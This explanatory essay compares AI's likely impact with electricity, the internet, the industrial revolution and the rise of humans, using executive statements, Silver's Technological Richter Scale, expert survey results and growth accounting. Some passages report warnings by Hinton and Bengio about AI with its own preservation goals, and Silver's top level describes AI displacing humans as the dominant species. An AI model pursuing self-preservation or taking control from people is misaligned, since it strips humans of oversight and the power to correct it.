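# How big is "big"? Comparing AI's impact to the internet, the industrial revolution and the rise of the human species

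## What people mean when they say AI will have a big impact

People often forecast the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it to the internet, the industrial revolution or the rise of the human species. Those who agree that AI will have "a big impact" may have different comparisons in mind, and so disagree about how fast the economy will grow, how long governments have to prepare, and whether people will remain in charge.

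### Statements by company leaders

The best known of these comparisons comes from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that AI was "more profound than fire or electricity or anything that we've done in the past". Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, noted that Pichai had said much the same at a town hall event in 2018, when he added that fire "kills people, too". His claim hardly changed in five years that included the release of ChatGPT, so it is hard to read as a response to evidence. It also ranks AI very high without indicating when its effects will arrive, since fire and electricity have such different timescales. Human ancestors used fire hundreds of thousands of years ago, while electricity spread through factories and homes within a few decades.

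In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, predicted that AI would be "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". He made the prediction in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, where he also called the internet and the mobile phone too small a comparison and preferred electricity or fire. He had explained the figures in a Stanford interview published that June (McDowell, 2026), saying that the change would take a decade instead of a century, which made it "like a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution", and that even this was probably too low.

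In a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said the first sign of AI's impact to look for was economic growth. He argued that anyone who compares AI to the industrial revolution should expect growth to match, and the rate he named was 10% a year for the world economy. He dismissed a company's announcement that it had reached some AI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

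All three men sell AI, which is a reason to discount their confidence. Hassabis himself suggested at Stanford that the public may be picking up on ulterior motives, such as raising money, in the way some of his peers talk. But this does not explain why the three men's forecasts differ so much, since all of them have something to gain from a high forecast.

### The three comparisons

The internet is at the modest end of the range, though it was still a large change by ordinary standards. It altered how people communicate, shop and look things up, destroyed some industries and created several of the world's most valuable companies. But life in a rich country in 2020 still resembled life in 1990, with similar jobs, governments and rates of economic growth. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, made a comparison near this level in an earlier letter to shareholders, reported by The Decoder,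 which called generative AI perhaps the biggest technological change since the internet. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, went further. According to Realtid's *Softbank-vd:n*, he told CNBC that AI could be up to 50 times bigger than the internet boom. That could refer to investment, profits or the effect on daily life, which would be very different claims. He made the comparison as SoftBank announced plans to put €75 billion into data centres and other AI infrastructure in France.

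The industrial revolution began in Britain between about 1760 and 1830, and the comparison usually includes the sustained growth that followed. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, from Second Thoughts, describes it as the end of a long period in which people had little power beyond muscle and some wind. Over several generations it moved most workers in the industrial countries off the land and raised living standards many times over. In 2016 the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least this large. People ran the new factories, owned them and fought over their profits, and an AI revolution on this model would also leave people in charge.

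The comparison to the rise of the human species drops that assumption. Second Thoughts notes that in billions of years of life on Earth, only *Homo sapiens* has built a technological civilisation, and it did so once it could advance through culture instead of waiting for genetic evolution. Other animals had no say in this and now live largely on human terms. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has said that it is "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view that these beings will soon be much smarter than people. Fortune quoted Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, comparing the building of machines that are far smarter than people and have "their own preservation goals" to creating a competitor to humanity. The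 comparison to the rise of humans does not settle whether the outcome is good. Second Thoughts, which also makes it, places such AI at the top of Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale and expects that things might go very well or very badly.

### Five questions inside the word "big"

Some of these disagreements are about how much will change and others about something else entirely. The word "big" runs together at least five questions:

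1. **Size.** How different is the world afterwards?
2. **Speed.** How long does the change take, from the first practical use to the bulk of the effects?
3. **Breadth.** How many parts of life does it reach?
4. **Reversibility.** Can people undo it if they dislike the result?
5. **Control.** Who makes the important decisions once it is over?

Nuclear weapons show how much the answers can differ for a single technology. Their impact came extremely fast. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, and the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs in August 1945. The impact is also extremely large, if one counts what a full nuclear war would do. But it is narrow, because the bomb transformed the work of generals and diplomats but did little to change how people farm, teach or run a shop, and its effect is hard to find in growth statistics. The impact is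 partly reversible, since South Africa dismantled its arsenal and Washington and Moscow have scrapped most of the warheads they held in the 1980s, but nobody can remove the knowledge of how to build one. Humans still control the weapons, through a handful of governments.

Electricity's impact was broad and gradual. It reached almost every workplace and household, and each new use built on earlier ones, with no single year marking the change. Large cities could no longer do without the grid, so the change became practically irreversible, though nobody had decided that it should. People and their institutions stayed in control throughout.

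Jassy has since adopted this larger comparison. In his April 2026 letter, as summarised by Amazon, he counted 40 years from Edison's first commercial power station in 1882 to the reorganisation of factories and homes, and said AI appears to be moving ten times faster. At that speed the change would take four years and, counted from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, would be complete by the end of 2026. As evidence, he cites ChatGPT gaining 100 million users in two months, but that figure measures how quickly people tried a product they could open in a browser. Edison's first customers also had electric light long before factories changed, because owners took decades to rebuild their plants around electric motors.

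The other statements also address different questions among the five. Pichai was describing breadth when he told the BBC, in an interview that Gizmodo covered, that AI would play a part in health care, education, manufacturing and the way people get information. His phrase "hyper progress", which ABP Live's *'No Technology Has Made Me Dream Bigger'* reported from a 2026 speech in India, is about speed. Hassabis gives numbers for size and speed, and Hinton and Bengio are talking about control.

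A person can, without contradiction, give a high answer to one question and a low answer to another. AI might give a few governments permanent means of surveillance while growth stays at 2%. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a Centre for Future Generations review for European policymakers, notes that some writers use "transformative" to mean AI that irreversibly changes who holds power, through surveillance or autonomous weapons. Reversibility and control can also depend on timing. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wants the United States to set up a body that would test the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry. Such a body is useful only while people can still slow the change down.

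### Measuring size and speed

Most attempts to measure the size and speed of AI's impact start from gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. The growth rate is the percentage by which GDP rises each year, adjusted for inflation. Patel put the world's GDP at about $100 trillion in his talk with Nadella, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion in the first year.

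Small differences in the growth rate add up because each year's growth builds on the last. An economy's doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by its percentage growth rate, so it doubles in about 35 years at 2% and about 7 years at 10%. Second Thoughts gives the hypothetical example of 10,000 robots on the asteroid Ceres that double their number every year. After ten years there are about 10 million, a thousandfold increase. If they then double every six months, their number grows a millionfold (a thousand squared) over the next decade, to about ten trillion.

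The same arithmetic shows how imprecise "ten times the industrial revolution" is. Suppose a century of industrialisation doubles a country's output. Ten times that gain would multiply output by 11, which would require growth of about 27% a year if it happened in a decade. But "ten times" might also mean ten doublings, which would multiply output by 1,024 and require the economy to double every year. Nadella's 10%, also a comparison with the industrial revolution, would multiply output by only 2.6 over a decade. Hassabis's "hundred X" describes pace rather than size, since a change ten times as large in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as fast but only ten times as big.

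Nadella's benchmark seems to overstate how fast economies grew during the industrial revolution. He told a Seattle audience in 2025, as GeekWire reported, that growth of 10% "may have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution", but economic historians usually put British growth in those decades at around 1 to 2% a year. Many rich countries already grow that fast, so taken literally, they already meet the standard of industrial-revolution growth. Britain's growth was new because it continued for generations, whereas earlier spurts had died out.

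GDP also mixes up different sources of growth. Amazon plans to invest about $200 billion in 2026, and data centre construction counts towards GDP as it happens, even if nobody later uses the building. Economists therefore look at total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. If a bakery sells more bread because it bought a second oven, it has used more capital. If it sells 5% more bread with the same oven and staff, its total factor productivity has risen by 5%. This is the usual measure of what technology contributes to growth, and it should rise if AI makes firms better at what they do.

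Some people call AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has much room to improve and comes to be widely used, for many purposes, with many effects on other technologies. Electricity fits this definition, but nuclear weapons don't. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that AI was "maybe *the* general purpose technology". The term describes how broad AI's impact will be, but not how large or how fast. Calling AI this also assumes, without argument, that it is a tool under human control.

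A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. A forecaster who groups AI with electricity and the computer will expect it to spread gradually over decades, while one who groups it with farming and the industrial revolution will expect the growth rate itself to change. The rise of humans is a single case, so no one can calculate a frequency from it. Forecasters could also group predictions about AI with all past predictions that everything was about to change. Most of those were wrong, which is a reason to expect less from AI. Second Thoughts acknowledges this point before arguing the other way.

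### Capability and impact

Capability forecasts cover what AI systems will be able to do, while impact forecasts cover what will change in the world as a result. The Centre for Future Generations separates the two and places adoption between them, because a system can have an ability that few people use, and people can use a system heavily with little result.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often blur the line between capability and impact. The term generally means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Hassabis sets a high bar, a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has", which he expects within a few years. Benjamin Larsen, who leads a council on AGI at the World Economic Forum, described a lower one, a system that can do tasks requiring human-like cognition "in a range of digital settings", and he allowed that some existing systems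 meet it to some extent. Both define AGI by capability. Nadella defines it by impact, saying AGI has arrived when the developed world is growing at 10%. By that definition, a machine that outthinks every person alive might not count as AGI if regulation or slow adoption held growth down. Microsoft has also used a threshold of $100 billion in profit, according to the Centre for Future Generations, which is about 0.1% of a year's world output and a hundredth of what Nadella's 10% growth would add in one year. Superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, is also defined by capability, so predicting when it will arrive is not the same as predicting when it will change how people live.

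AI's impact can come long after the technology is available. Nadella expects deploying working AI agents to be "a real challenge" because firms must change how they operate. He compared this to how a multinational company prepared its forecasts before the personal computer, by sending faxes and memos from office to office. A spreadsheet is of little use until someone redesigns that routine. For similar reasons, Second Thoughts considers massive change within a few years unrealistic, but it still sees a strong case that AI comparable in effect to the emergence of humans will exist within 50 years.

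DeepMind's AlphaFold is already capable of predicting the shapes of proteins. Laboratories had determined about 150,000 protein structures in half a century, and DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict some 200 million. Hassabis says three million researchers now use the results. The impact he wants is new medicines, but he still describes drug discovery in months instead of years as a hope. He told the Stanford audience that his field had to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer "and actually cure cancer". In the same conversation he said he was astounded by economists who ask where AI shows up in GDP, but he answered their question about its impact so far with a forecast.

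## Ranking technologies by importance: the Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, an American statistician known for his election forecasts, introduced the Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge* (2024). It ranks inventions from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. Researchers have since used it to ask experts how important AI will be, so it is the closest thing forecasters have to a shared measure of a technology's impact.

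Silver's scale borrows two properties from the earthquake scale that Charles Richter devised in 1935. It is logarithmic, so a technology at one level has ten times the impact of one at the level below. Higher levels are also rarer, just as magnitude 7 earthquakes occur about a tenth as often as magnitude 6 ones.

*AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the scale in full. The first five levels run from a half-formed thought in the shower to a product that leads its category, such as the top brand of windscreen wipers. The table gives levels 6 to 10. Its last column lists the examples that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave experts in a survey using the scale.

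| Level | Silver's description | Silver's examples | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disrupts its own field, with some effects beyond it; a candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the video cassette recorder (6.8 or 6.9) | Video cassette recorder |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) | Credit cards, social media |
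| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Changes the course of human history beyond dispute | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Agriculture, the wheel, the industrial revolution |
| 10 | Starts a new epoch and alters the fate of the planet | AI taking the dominant position from humans, or another "technological singularity" | The rise of humans |

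Silver's levels 6 to 9 rank inventions by the size and breadth of their effects, but his main example of level 10 is AI taking over humans' position as the dominant species. He reasons that this would start a new epoch, because humans became dominant during the Holocene, the geological epoch of roughly the past 12,000 years. The survey's example, the rise of humans, doesn't specify whether people would still be in charge.

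### What each level multiplies by ten

The Richter scale measures a physical quantity, but Silver doesn't name one for technology. A magnitude 7 earthquake shakes the ground about ten times as far as a magnitude 6 at the same distance, and it releases about 32 times as much energy.

Money is one possible measure of a technology's importance. Silver placed blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz objected, citing an estimate by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that the time microwaves have saved is worth $4.5 trillion, while all cryptocurrencies together had a market value of about $2 trillion. If $4.5 trillion makes a 6 and each further point means ten times the value, a 9 would be worth $4,500 trillion, about 45 years of the world's current output, and a 10 would be worth 450 years of it. Those sums are at least imaginable for farming,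 which most people alive today could not do without. But a technology's total value keeps rising for as long as people use it, so this measure favours old technologies like fire and the wheel over recent ones.

Nuclear weapons have little effect on daily life and do not fit a money scale. Silver calls them "something of an odd case" and puts them at 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. He says this matters "in expected-value terms", which means multiplying the size of a possible loss by its probability. He therefore ranks the bomb mostly by what it could do, unlike credit cards, which he ranks by their effects so far. If AI carried a large enough risk of catastrophe, it could already be a 9 by the same standard as the bomb, even if it had not changed anyone's working day.

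Technologies at the same level can also differ greatly in impact. Silver uses decimals, so an invention at 8.9 has about eight times the impact of one at 8.0, though both are at level 8. Electricity and the internet may be such a pair. In Mowshowitz's Twitter polls, electricity easily beat both the internet and cars, but polls like these only rank inventions and don't measure how much more important one is than another.

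Electricity and the internet also raise a problem of double counting, because the internet runs on electricity. If electricity gets credit for everything that depends on it, it has to outrank the internet. By the same logic, agriculture has to outrank the printing press, although both are at level 9, since hunter-gatherer societies could not have supported printers. One expert in the survey called today's AI an extension of the internet and the internet an extension of the printing press. On that view, it is unclear how much of AI's impact should be credited to AI rather than to those earlier technologies.

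Blockchain shows how far two informed people can disagree. In another poll, Mowshowitz compared it with several level 6 inventions. It lost badly, and he moved it to "at best a low 6". He and Silver therefore differ by about a factor of ten on the importance of a technology that was about 15 years old and had public data on its users, prices and transactions.

The second borrowed property, rarity, holds only roughly. The scale's labels imply one level 8 invention per century and one level 9 per millennium, yet electric power, cars and the internet all arrived within about a hundred years. Among Silver's level 9 examples, agriculture, the wheel, the printing press and nuclear weapons all date from the last 12,000 years, and the printing press and nuclear weapons from the last 600. Large changes may have become more frequent, or people may overrate recent ones. Both explanations are probably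 partly right, but the first supports ranking AI highly, while the second is a reason to doubt a high ranking.

### Where the industrial revolution belongs

Silver's examples of level 9, as quoted by Mowshowitz, don't include the industrial revolution. A likely reason is that he was ranking inventions, and the industrial revolution combined many inventions with new ways of organising work. Murphy and colleagues added it to level 9 in their survey and dropped fire, the printing press and nuclear weapons from the examples. Their summary of the results, however, describes level 9 as a technology "like the printing press or the Industrial Revolution". Second Thoughts also places the industrial revolution below level 10, beside agriculture and the atomic bomb.

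Level 9 seems about right for the industrial revolution together with the sustained growth that followed. But that growth depended partly on electricity and cars, which are rated 8 separately, so the scale counts them twice. The changes in Britain between 1760 and 1830 were much smaller, and an 8 might be reasonable for those alone.

With the industrial revolution at exactly 9.0, some company leaders' forecasts can be placed on the scale. Hassabis's "10x of the Industrial Revolution" would be a 10, level with the rise of humans. Son's forecast of 50 times the internet boom would be about 9.7, if the internet is an 8.0 and he meant impact on society rather than money. Neither man was using Silver's scale, and Hassabis may not have meant to forecast anything comparable to the appearance of a new dominant species.

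The survey's choice of examples affects the answers too. Murphy and colleagues left the internet out of level 8, so a respondent who expects AI to have as much impact as the internet has to choose between social media at level 7 and electricity at level 8. A respondent who chooses level 9 might be thinking of an impact like the wheel's, which is smaller than transformative AI requires. The probability that experts give to level 9 or above is therefore only a rough estimate of how likely they think transformative AI is.

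### Impact so far and eventual impact

Silver's past examples have had decades or millennia to take effect, but AI has not, so anyone who ranks it must decide whether to count future effects. Mowshowitz counts them. When GPT-4 was among the best models, he accepted that AI had not yet had as much impact as the inventions at level 7. He still thought an 8.0 was "already baked in", because people would take years to make full use of existing models. Including the improvements he was confident of, he put AI at 8.5.

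The survey asks about AI's impact at the end of 2040, 18 years after the launch of ChatGPT. Electricity had changed few factories or homes 18 years after Edison's first power station, so an expert in 1882 who foresaw everything it would eventually do should still have given it a low rank for 1900. Respondents who give AI a low rank for 2040 may likewise expect its effects to be large but slow to arrive.

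Several experts who gave low answers argued this way. One wrote that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and that computers took about 25. The same expert wrote that the internet took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. Experts who gave high answers replied that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

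Respondents also disagreed about AI's impact so far. According to Murphy and colleagues, many of those with high forecasts thought that AI had already reached level 7, and some argued for level 8, pointing to its effects on geopolitics, energy planning, education and biomedical research. Those with low forecasts often put today's AI at 5 or 6. If the scale is taken literally, the gap between a 5 and an 8 is a factor of a thousand.

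Another difficulty is the question's wording, which refers to AI's "net impact on human society". If "net" means benefits minus harms, a technology that did enormous good and equally enormous damage would rank near the bottom. Silver avoids this by treating size and value separately. His chart shows the odds of good and bad outcomes at each level, with very good and very bad outcomes equally likely at level 10. Mowshowitz thinks the odds at that level are worse.

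### Whether AI could stop at level 9

Mowshowitz doubts that AI could reach level 9 and stay there. In what he calls the "AI-fizzle world", progress ends at about the level of GPT-5 and AI is "only internet big". He thinks any substantial advance beyond that would take AI into the 9s. But an AI that powerful would probably either be a superintelligence or be able to help build one, and he rates the arrival of anything smarter than people as at least a 10, even if people keep control. If AI stayed at level 9 for long, there would have to be a reason progress stopped there, and he says he finds such a world hard even to imagine.

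If he is right, the debate over whether AI will be "another industrial revolution" is about an outcome that would not last. He wants sceptics to say plainly that they expect about an 8, and to agree that anything higher would be worrying. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and stronger models. If those count as a substantial advance, his account implies that level 9 is already on its way. This is a claim about eventual impact, so today's statistics cannot confirm or refute it.

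The argument is weakest where it infers intelligence from impact. Level 9 measures how much society changes, and the printing press and the wheel reached it though neither is intelligent. AI could plausibly reach level 9 by doing most routine office work at very low cost, while still being unable to make the discoveries that would lead to a better AI. Mowshowitz accepts that one version of this is possible. He dismisses most of the more than thirty arguments he lists against transformational AI, but he takes seriously the idea that progress follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off as training data run out and returns diminish.

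Even an AI that could design its successor might take a long time to change the world. One expert in the survey pointed out that a bottleneck matters more as everything around it speeds up. If world shipping grew enormously, a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would do far more damage. The economy may contain thousands of such bottlenecks that nobody will notice until other work gets faster. Other experts named energy, production capacity and chips as bottlenecks. These limits could hold AI at level 9 for decades, but they could equally keep it at level 8. Bottlenecks are therefore a reply to Mowshowitz on timing, but not evidence that AI would end up at level 9.

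### What the experts expect by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey, in June 2025. The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The institute also recruited 60 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the American public.

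Each respondent divided 100% across levels 5 to 10, according to how likely they thought AI was to have each level of impact by the end of 2040. Murphy and colleagues told them that nobody would ever score the answers, since the question is "inherently subjective". They instead offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations, so respondents had no financial incentive to be accurate.

In the first round, in summer 2025, the experts on average gave AI a 63% chance of reaching level 8 or above and a 32% chance of reaching level 9 or above. The public gave 43% and 22%. The institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and people in the industry, although economists have a reputation for scepticism about AI.

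The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' average probabilities as 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The superforecasters' averages were close to these, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The experts therefore gave a 35% chance of level 9 or above, only three points higher than in 2025, and some of that change may come from differences in who replied.

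The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times provide a better measure of the shift. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Each level represents ten times the impact of the last, so the experts' estimate of AI's impact rose by about 60% and the superforecasters' more than doubled.

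Those conversions overstate how firm the shift is. Of the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much, so about a quarter changed their view of AI's impact by more than a factor of ten in nine months. The shift is clearer in the levels people thought most likely. The share of returning experts who chose level 8 as most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8, which 43% chose.

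The experts gave a 30% probability to level 7 or below, almost as much as to levels 9 and 10 together, so a mean near 8 doesn't show that they agree AI will be like electricity. The mean level also differs from the expected impact, which depends heavily on the 11% probability of level 10.

These probabilities are much higher than Silver's second property implies. With one level 9 technology per millennium, the chance of a new one in any 15-year period is about 1.5%. AI is already a strong candidate for a high level, so applying the earthquake pattern to AI itself gives a less extreme comparison. About one in ten earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more reaches 9. The experts gave AI a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8 and a 35% chance of reaching at least level 9, which implies a one in two chance of reaching 9 if it reaches 8. They evidently think AI differs from most inventions that reach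 level 8, and many of them explained that it adds to human intelligence, may surpass it, and could help to improve itself.

Some of the probability given to the top levels may come from the form of the question. People who are unsure tend to spread their probability across whatever options they see, and an even spread over six levels would put 17% on each. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an extreme case from the institute's earlier work on human extinction. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. One of the researchers behind the report replied that this was a problem of eliciting very low probabilities. That is a fair distinction for answers as high as 24%, but it is less reassuring about the 11%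 at level 10.

### How this fits with the panel's forecast for AGI

In the 2026 round, the institute also asked about AGI, which it defined strictly. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

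The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and slightly more by the end of 2040. Yet the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would reach level 9 or above by the end of 2040. Even if AGI always led to level 9 immediately, it could account for only a little over 20 of those 35 percentage points. If the forecasts are taken at face value, the other 13 or so must come from AI that changes the course of history without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. For example, a system that outperformed people in most occupations but failed in a few would not qualify.

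The calculation is only approximate because the AGI figures are medians, while the impact figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. If three experts gave AGI by 2040 chances of 5%, 20% and 80%, the median would be 20% but the mean would be 35%, and using the mean would close the gap. The product of two medians may also differ from the median of the products calculated for each expert. The figures suggest that many experts expect a level 9 impact without AGI, but confirming this would require comparing each expert's answers to both questions.

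The AGI question also measures when experts will recognise AGI, which could be some time after a company builds it. In a similar question in 2025, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI progress by 2030. It reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The same critic pointed out that a forecast of Joe Biden winning 55% of the vote does not give him a 55% chance of winning, and the institute changed its wording. The institute avoids this mistake in the AGI question by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, and in the impact question by asking for probabilities directly.

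The panel may also be underestimating how quickly AI is improving. In the same survey, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

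## Electricity, computers and the internet as the comparison

Level 8 of Silver's scale, which includes electricity and the internet, is the easiest to quantify because economists have measured how much electricity and computers added to economic growth. Each technology added about 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year to American growth, and added the most decades after it first went on sale.

### What electricity and computers added to growth

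Growth accounting estimates how much of economic growth comes from labour, capital and productivity, or from a single technology. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied this method to electricity and information technology in the United States and to steam in Britain. A new technology adds to growth when firms buy more equipment that uses it and when the makers of that equipment become more productive. Firms that use the equipment may also gain more than they paid for, for instance by finding a better way to organise a factory. Economists call this extra gain a spillover.

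Crafts calculated the equipment's contribution to growth by multiplying the growth rate of the stock by the share of national income it earned. American firms' stock of computer hardware grew by 35.9% a year in the late 1990s, and hardware earned 1.8% of national income, so it added about 0.65 percentage points a year to growth. Software and communications equipment added another 0.71 points, and productivity gains in making computers and chips added 0.50, for a total of 1.86 points a year.

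The table gives his totals. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Technology (United States) | Years | Contribution to growth, percentage points a year | As a share of growth in output per person | Implied growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% | 2.0% a year |
| Electricity, 1920s only | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% | 2.1% a year |
| Information technology | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% | 2.3% a year |
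| Information technology | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% | 1.4% a year |
| Information technology | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% | 3.3% a year |

In the late 1990s, information technology accounted for more than half of the growth in American output per person, yet output per person grew by only 3.3% a year. In the other periods it grew by between 1.4% and 2.3% a year, which is ordinary for a rich country. A technology can therefore be the main source of growth without making growth unusually fast, because older sources contribute less as new ones replace them.

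If AI added as much as information technology did in its best five years, the economy would be about 10% larger after five years than without it. At information technology's 1974–90 pace, the gain would be about 7% after ten years. Both paces are far below the 10% annual growth that Nadella wants to see.

Crafts's figures are gross: they assume that investors would not have put the same money into something else. Factory owners could have got part of the gain from electric motors by buying better steam engines instead. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody has done for early motors. Crafts estimated that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points a year to the figure for information technology, and that without it the figure for computers before 1995 is similar to that for electricity before 1929. He probably overstated electricity's contribution,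 since he applied its 1925 share of the capital stock to the whole period from 1899.

The internet has no row of its own, and the accounts stop in 2000, before most of its effects on daily life. American productivity growth stayed high for a few more years, then slowed in the mid-2000s, shortly before the smartphone arrived. People began using their phones for maps, shopping, banking and video calls during a period of weak growth. GDP misses some of the benefit because it includes the sale of a printed encyclopedia but hardly counts the use of a free one. This suggests that growth understates the internet's effect on how people live, and the same would apply to free AI services.

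### Why the gains came late

Manufacturers were probably using electricity to drive machinery by 1883, a year after Edison's first power station opened. Yet in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. It took about two more decades for motors to supply half of that power. These figures come from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), which made electrification the standard comparison for slow gains from computers.

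Falling prices and better motors explain some of the delay, but much of it came from how factories worked. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electricity replaced. One large steam engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room.

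At first, factory owners replaced only the steam engine with an electric motor. They kept the shafts and belts, so one big motor might drive more than a thousand looms. For large plants, steam was often still cheaper. Later, owners divided the machines into groups, each with a smaller motor and a short shaft. Finally they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Without overhead shafts, factories no longer needed heavy multi-storey buildings, and owners could place machines in the order of the work.

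The gains appeared in the 1920s. According to the figures in Devine's article, American manufacturers raised output by 41% between 1909 and 1919, using 25% more labour and 71% more capital. In the following decade they raised output by 64% with 5% less labour and only 8% more capital.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this surge to a new kind of factory built around electric power. Crafts took his spillover figure from a related study by the same economists, which compared industries that had adopted unit drive to different extents. The results implied that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so reorganising factories added about 0.7 points a year to measured growth in the whole economy, more than twice the roughly 0.3 points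 from electricity's other effects.

Even so, unit drive explains only about half of the rise in manufacturing productivity growth, which went from 0.5% a year before 1919 to 5.3% in the 1920s. Managers were also making other changes to how they ran factories, and the American labour market was changing too. The link between electrification and productivity was weaker in some other industrial countries, which suggests that electricity made the surge possible but did not guarantee it.

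Computers seemed to repeat the early part of this story. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle that became known as the productivity paradox. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why anyone had expected more so soon. Information technology was already adding about 0.7 points a year, more than electricity had at a similar stage, but its share of the economy was too small for even very fast growth in computing to show up clearly. It had not produced the kind of large productivity gain among its users that electricity produced in the factories of the 1920s.

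Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, also found a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam, electricity and information technology. The lag may be getting shorter. It was about 40 years for electricity, counting from Edison's power station, and about 25 for computers, counting from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the surge after 1995. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, describes the lag as substantial for steam and electricity, but not for information technology. Steam was the slowest, with gains only after 1830, according to an IMF article (2025). But these intervals depend heavily on the starting date. Companies were buying computers in the 1950s, and counting from then makes the lag about as long as for electricity.

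### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can make productivity look worse at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a new technology also have to train staff, redesign jobs and write new software. This work is an investment because it will raise output later, but national accounts leave much of it out. Statisticians therefore count the hours spent on it but miss much of what those hours produced.

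Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make 100 units a year, and it takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work. Output falls from 10,000 units to 9,000, so measured productivity drops by 10%, because the redesign isn't counted as output. If the redesign then raises output per worker by 20%, the firm makes 12,000 units when everyone returns to production. Measured productivity rises by a third that year, which overstates the 20% gain. A graph of measured productivity over time looks roughly like a J, with a dip followed by a steep climb.

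Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting hidden investment in computer hardware and software would make the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% higher than official figures show. Their model infers the value of this investment from the share prices of the firms that make it, so the correction is too large if those shares are overpriced.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI over weak productivity figures in its first few years. But it offers little support for an optimistic forecast, because the early dip looks the same whether firms are building something valuable or wasting their employees' time. The two cases look different only later, when productivity either starts to rise or doesn't.

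### "AI as Normal Technology"

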